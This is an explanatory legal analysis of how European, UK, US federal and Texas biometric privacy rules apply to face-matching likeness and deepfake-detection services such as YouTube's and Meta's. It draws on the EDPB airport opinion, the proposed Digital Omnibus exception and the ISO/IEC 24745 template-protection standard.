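Under European and British law, a company has to show that it needs to scan faces at all. In Illinois, a company that gives proper notice and gets a written release can generally go ahead. The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Four of its rules matter most to a likeness service:

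- Special protection: a company may not use biometric data to identify a particular person unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Explicit consent is the most common.
- Purpose limitation: a company that collects data for one stated purpose may not use it for another that is incompatible with it.
- Necessity: a company may process only what its purpose requires, and should choose a less intrusive method if one works as well.
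- Protection by design: a company must build these limits into its system from the start.

Consent lifts the ban on biometric identification, but a company must still follow the other three rules, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024). The Board brings together the EU's national data protection regulators. Its opinion also distinguishes a picture of a face from measurements of that face, so the cook's selfie video becomes biometric data only when software extracts a template from it. Unlike BIPA, the GDPR protects the video even without a template, as ordinary personal data.

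The UK's ICO takes a similar position in its biometric guidance. It applies the special protection to both one-to-one and one-to-many matching, considers explicit consent the exception most companies will need to rely on, and expects them to offer an alternative to people who refuse.

### Whether YouTube may scan people who never enrolled

YouTube relies on consent for enrolled people and on "legitimate interests" for its other processing, which includes scanning strangers. Legitimate interests let a company process personal data without asking if it has a genuine reason, needs the data for that reason and doesn't override people's rights. But they are not among the exceptions to the ban on biometric identification, so YouTube can rely on them to scan the face of the boy in the background of the cook's video only if that scan falls outside the ban.

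YouTube can argue that the ban does not apply to its scan of the boy's face. The ban covers biometric data that a company processes to identify someone uniquely. YouTube measures the boy's face to check whether it is the cook's, discards the result and never tries to find out who the boy is.

European regulators have rejected this reasoning in a very similar case. The Board's guidelines on video devices describe a hypothetical hotel whose cameras use face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have consented, but the cameras must scan every other guest to find them. The Board considered this unlawful unless all those guests consent too. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Data Processing Through Video Devices* summarises the general position that businesses installing such systems for their own purposes will mostly need "the explicit consent of all individuals". The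 VIPs correspond to YouTube's enrolled creators, and the other guests to the boy.

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2019), the English High Court reached a similar conclusion. It held that officers who compared passers-by with a watchlist were processing the biometric data of everyone they scanned to identify them, even though the system almost immediately deleted the data of people who didn't match. The police lost on appeal for other reasons.

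On the Board's reading, legitimate interests alone are not enough to justify an exception to the ban. YouTube could reply that the Board's guidelines don't bind courts and that *Bridges* concerned a separate part of UK law. It could add that a hotel can ask its guests for consent, whereas a platform can't contact strangers in a video. That makes consent impractical, but it doesn't create an exception to the ban.

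Two other exceptions might help. One covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, but the boy didn't post the cook's video. The other covers a substantial public interest laid down in law. A country that banned unauthorised deepfakes, as Denmark proposes to do, could also authorise platforms to scan for them and limit what the platforms keep. The UK already has a condition for preventing or detecting unlawful acts when asking for consent would defeat the purpose. It fits a search of suspected scam ads much better than a search of every upload, since most uploads are lawful.

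### How Meta brought its scam search to Europe

Meta left the UK and the EU out of its first trial of face matching against scam ads. It extended the face matching to both in 2025, after talks with regulators. The ICO supervises Meta in the UK, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission is its lead supervisor in the EU because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin.

In the UK and the EU, Meta searches for a public figure's face only if that person has opted in. This respects their choice but leaves public figures who ignore the notification unprotected.

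One person's opt-in doesn't cover the other people in the ads. If a scammer puts a famous investor's face beside a stock photo of a customer, Meta may have to measure the customer's face too. Meta has a better case than YouTube that this is necessary, because Meta checks only ads that already look suspicious. Either regulator could still investigate, because talks with a regulator before a launch don't amount to a ruling that the search is lawful.

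### Where airports may keep a traveller's face

The Board's fullest comparison of storage designs concerns airports. France's regulator asked it in February 2024 whether airports and airlines could use face recognition to speed up security checks, bag drop, boarding and access to lounges. The European Data Protection Board compared four arrangements:

| Where the template is | Who controls access | Matching | Storage period | Conclusion |
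|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller's own device | The traveller | One-to-one | The airport deletes its data after each check | Acceptable in principle, with safeguards |
| Encrypted database at the airport | The traveller, who alone holds the key | One-to-one | For example, a year after the last flight | Acceptable in principle, if the operator can justify the period |
| Encrypted database at the airport | The airport operator | One-to-many | About 48 hours | Unacceptable |
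| Encrypted storage in the cloud | The airline or its supplier | One-to-many | Possibly as long as the customer has an account | Unacceptable |

Encryption didn't make the last two arrangements acceptable, because the companies held the keys. The Board worried that a breach could let thieves identify travellers elsewhere, and that travellers couldn't change their faces afterwards. Deleting templates after 48 hours reduced the risk, but the Board didn't treat this as decisive, since an operator could later lengthen the period. It weighed these risks against "a slight increase in convenience and speed of the checks".

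YouTube's likeness store resembles the airline's cloud in that it is central, serves one-to-many matching, and lets YouTube use the templates without the enrolled person doing anything. Its three-year limit also restarts at each sign-in, so for an active user it works much like storage for the life of the account. Encrypting the store would not resolve the Board's objection unless someone other than YouTube held the key.

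But the Board's opinion covered only airports, and its weighing of drawbacks and benefits doesn't transfer easily to likeness detection. A traveller who dislikes face recognition can show a passport and lose a few minutes. The cook has no equally effective alternative to a central search for finding unknown fakes among 20 million new videos a day. Finding a sexual deepfake is also a much larger benefit than a shorter queue. A central search could therefore be necessary for likeness detection even though it was unnecessary for boarding a plane. That would justify storing a template, but not keeping the selfie video beside it for years.

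The arrangement in which the traveller holds the key is hard to copy in a likeness search because it relies on the traveller being at the gate. She shows a code containing the key, and the equipment there decrypts her template and compares it with one face. A likeness search has to run even while the cook is asleep, so either the cook gives the server her key or the server compares templates without decrypting them. The Board mentions homomorphic encryption as one way to protect exchanges between an app and a server, but it didn't assess a search that runs entirely on encrypted templates.

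The Board's protection for bystanders is the hardest to apply to platforms. The Board wants airports to use separate lanes and aim their cameras so that they capture no image of anyone who hasn't agreed, even if nobody records or processes it. This is far stricter than discarding a scan afterwards, and no platform that searches ordinary uploads could comply.

The Board also says that consent to face recognition should come without incentives or "additional advantages in return", which could affect YouTube's plans. If YouTube let only enrolled people earn money from videos that use their likeness, a regulator could ask whether they had consented freely. YouTube could avoid this problem by letting people who haven't enrolled claim revenue from videos they find themselves.

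### Europe's proposed exception for identity checks

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. One change would add an exception to the ban on biometric identification. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package*, the exception would apply when a company needs biometric data to confirm someone's identity and that person has sole control of the data and the means of checking it.

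Under a May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which reflects negotiations between the member states' governments, a person has "sole control" of their data only if they can decide when and how a company uses it. The company must also have no technical ability to read the data in decrypted form or to use it for anything beyond the comparison. The draft's two examples are storage on the person's own device and encrypted storage with the company when only the person holds the key. These closely match the two airport arrangements that the Board accepted.

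Supporters and critics disagree about how strict the exception should be:

- The digital rights group EDRi (2025) objects that companies could use biometrics when they merely "say" the data stays under the person's control.
- The EU's data protection authorities welcomed the exception but wanted it to be clear that companies should use less intrusive checks where reasonable, as Addleshaw Goddard reports.
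- Cairney and Jouannin, in *Digital Omnibus*, a presentation for the airline industry, complain that travellers would have to give permission again at each step of a journey. They want an option to match a face against a limited group of travellers who have agreed.
- Eurosmart (2026), which represents digital security companies, wants the exception to cover one-to-many matching too, if no single organisation can read the stored data.

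Eurosmart's proposal matters most for likeness detection, because it would reward a platform for splitting templates between independent servers. Eurosmart's members would profit from selling such systems, but the technical argument is reasonable for the enrolled person, though it doesn't cover strangers. Splitting the cook's template would stop YouTube from reading it, but YouTube would still have to measure the boy's face to make the comparison.

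The proposed exception would cover a phone that confirms its owner's face during account recovery. It would also cover a check like World's Deep Face if regulators accepted that its users had sole control. It would not cover YouTube's or Meta's searches, which are both one-to-many.

The exception is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White reports that the position includes new safeguards for biometric verification (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Talks can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). EU leaders had wanted a deal by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, progress report, 2026).

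The same package would make it easier to train AI on personal data. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new article would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests instead of consent. Rudl notes that people would keep a right to object. The change would help Google less with the cook's template than with her published episodes, because using the template would still require an exception for sensitive data. The Commission has also proposed such an exception for AI development. An earlier revision by the member states narrowed that exception, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. A developer that can't remove sensitive data without disproportionate effort would have to protect it against any further use.

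### The FTC's policy on biometrics

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in May 2023 it issued a policy statement on how it would apply that power to biometrics. It warned companies against collecting biometric information secretly, making false claims about accuracy, and failing to assess foreseeable harm or check their suppliers. The statement's definition of biometric information includes photographs and recordings that could identify someone, so it covers the cook's selfie video as well as her template.

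Later that year the agency treated false matches as a harm when it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. A settlement barred the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The customers had never enrolled with Rite Aid, so the case is a warning to any service that acts on a match without checking it.

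The statement carries less weight than a law or a formal rule. Of the three Democratic commissioners who adopted it, one left in early 2025 and President Trump dismissed the other two that March, so it is uncertain how far the agency would now follow its broad account of unfairness. The FTC would keep the underlying power even if it withdrew the statement, and the OkCupid settlement shows that it still pursues companies over broken privacy promises. YouTube's written assurances about training may be easier for the agency to enforce than any general duty to assess harm.

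### Texas and its exemptions for AI

Texas requires a company to inform people and get their consent before capturing a face or voice identifier for a commercial purpose. Unlike Illinois, it doesn't require consent in writing, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation. A company must generally destroy the data within a year after the purpose for collecting it ends.

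Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over Facebook's old system for recognising people in photos. Google agreed in May 2025 to pay the state $1.375 billion, but that sum also settled claims about location tracking and private browsing, so it doesn't show what the biometric claims alone were worth. Neither company admitted wrongdoing, and no court decided whether a temporary scan of a stranger breaks the law.

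Since January 2026, Texas has exempted the use of biometric identifiers to develop and train AI, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. The exemption wouldn't cover a matching model, which identifies specific individuals. A video generator doesn't usually identify anyone, so a company could argue that it may train one on faces without biometric consent, including the faces of people who enrolled to prevent deepfakes.

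Another exemption covers AI systems that detect or prevent fraud, harassment and deceptive activity. A likeness service could plausibly rely on it, which would make Texas law more permissive than Illinois law about scanning strangers. If a company later uses training data for a commercial purpose outside the exemptions, the storage and destruction rules and the penalties apply again.

Texas also clarified that having a picture online doesn't count as consent unless the person in it made it public. The boy therefore hasn't consented by appearing in the cook's video. A company might argue that the cook has, because she published her own face.

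### What ISO/IEC 24745 asks for and how to test it

A company that says it can't read its templates may cite ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard that calls for templates to be irreversible, renewable and unlinkable. The standard also covers keeping biometric data confidential and intact in storage and in transit. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The European Data Protection Board says recognised standards can help a company choose suitable security measures, but the company must still check that they suit its own system.

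Conformity is difficult to test because no laboratory can try every attack. A method can seem irreversible until someone tries a new one, as PolyProtect with randomly chosen keys did. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30136, specifies how to measure and report a protection method's accuracy and resistance to attack, but not how much risk a buyer should accept.

A claim of conformity is useful only if it comes with details of the test. A buyer should ask whether the simulated attacker had the keys, which recognition model the attacker used, and how strict the threshold for success was. To test unlinkability, the tester should try to match protected templates of the same person from two databases.

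### Duties that depend on the design

Before a company starts any data processing that is likely to endanger people's rights, it must assess the risks in writing. The Board thinks airports would probably need this impact assessment even when templates stay on travellers' phones, because the airports would process biometric data on a large scale. The GDPR may also apply to the developer of a likeness app that never sees a template, because the EU's highest court has held that a company can share responsibility for processing without having access to the data. In *G.T. v. Samsung*, by contrast, the court based its decision on access and control.

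Under the GDPR, a company must tell its regulator about a breach within 72 hours, unless harm is unlikely. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, unless encryption makes the stolen data unintelligible. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Digital Omnibus would require companies to notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches. The table applies the current rules to the five designs.

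| Design | Impact assessment | Notice after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment with the platform | Needed, and should cover strangers | Regulator and enrolled people |
| Matching on the person's own device | Probably needed for a widely used app | Usually none from the developer if one user loses a phone |
| Server templates the operator can't read | Needed, including who holds the keys | People may not need notice if the keys are safe |
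| Matching reported files | Probably needed for intimate images | Depends on whether the hashes can be linked to people |
| Proof of which recordings are genuine | Depends on what the issuer knows about signers | Urgent if a leak could expose an anonymous author |

File matching doesn't measure faces, but the GDPR also gives special protection to data about people's sex lives, which could include a list showing who reported intimate pictures.

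Services that enrol people should offer an alternative to those who refuse. YouTube partly does this by accepting privacy complaints from anyone about individual videos. This is much weaker than automatic search, but requiring a face scan before accepting a complaint would be very hard to justify. A service could also let people prove their identity to staff instead of sending a selfie and a document, though this would cost more.

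The Board wants operators to keep data for the shortest possible time and let people choose a shorter period than the default. A teacher who enrols after one frightening incident could then set her template to expire after six months. With on-device matching, she can delete the template herself. A hash of an intimate picture may need to be kept much longer, because the picture could reappear years later and deleting the hash would end the protection.

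Using the collected faces or voices for training needs its own permission under every design. The European Data Protection Board lists training among the other uses that an airport's safeguards should prevent. YouTube's separate, optional checkbox is a sensible way to ask, provided that declining doesn't make the search worse for that person.
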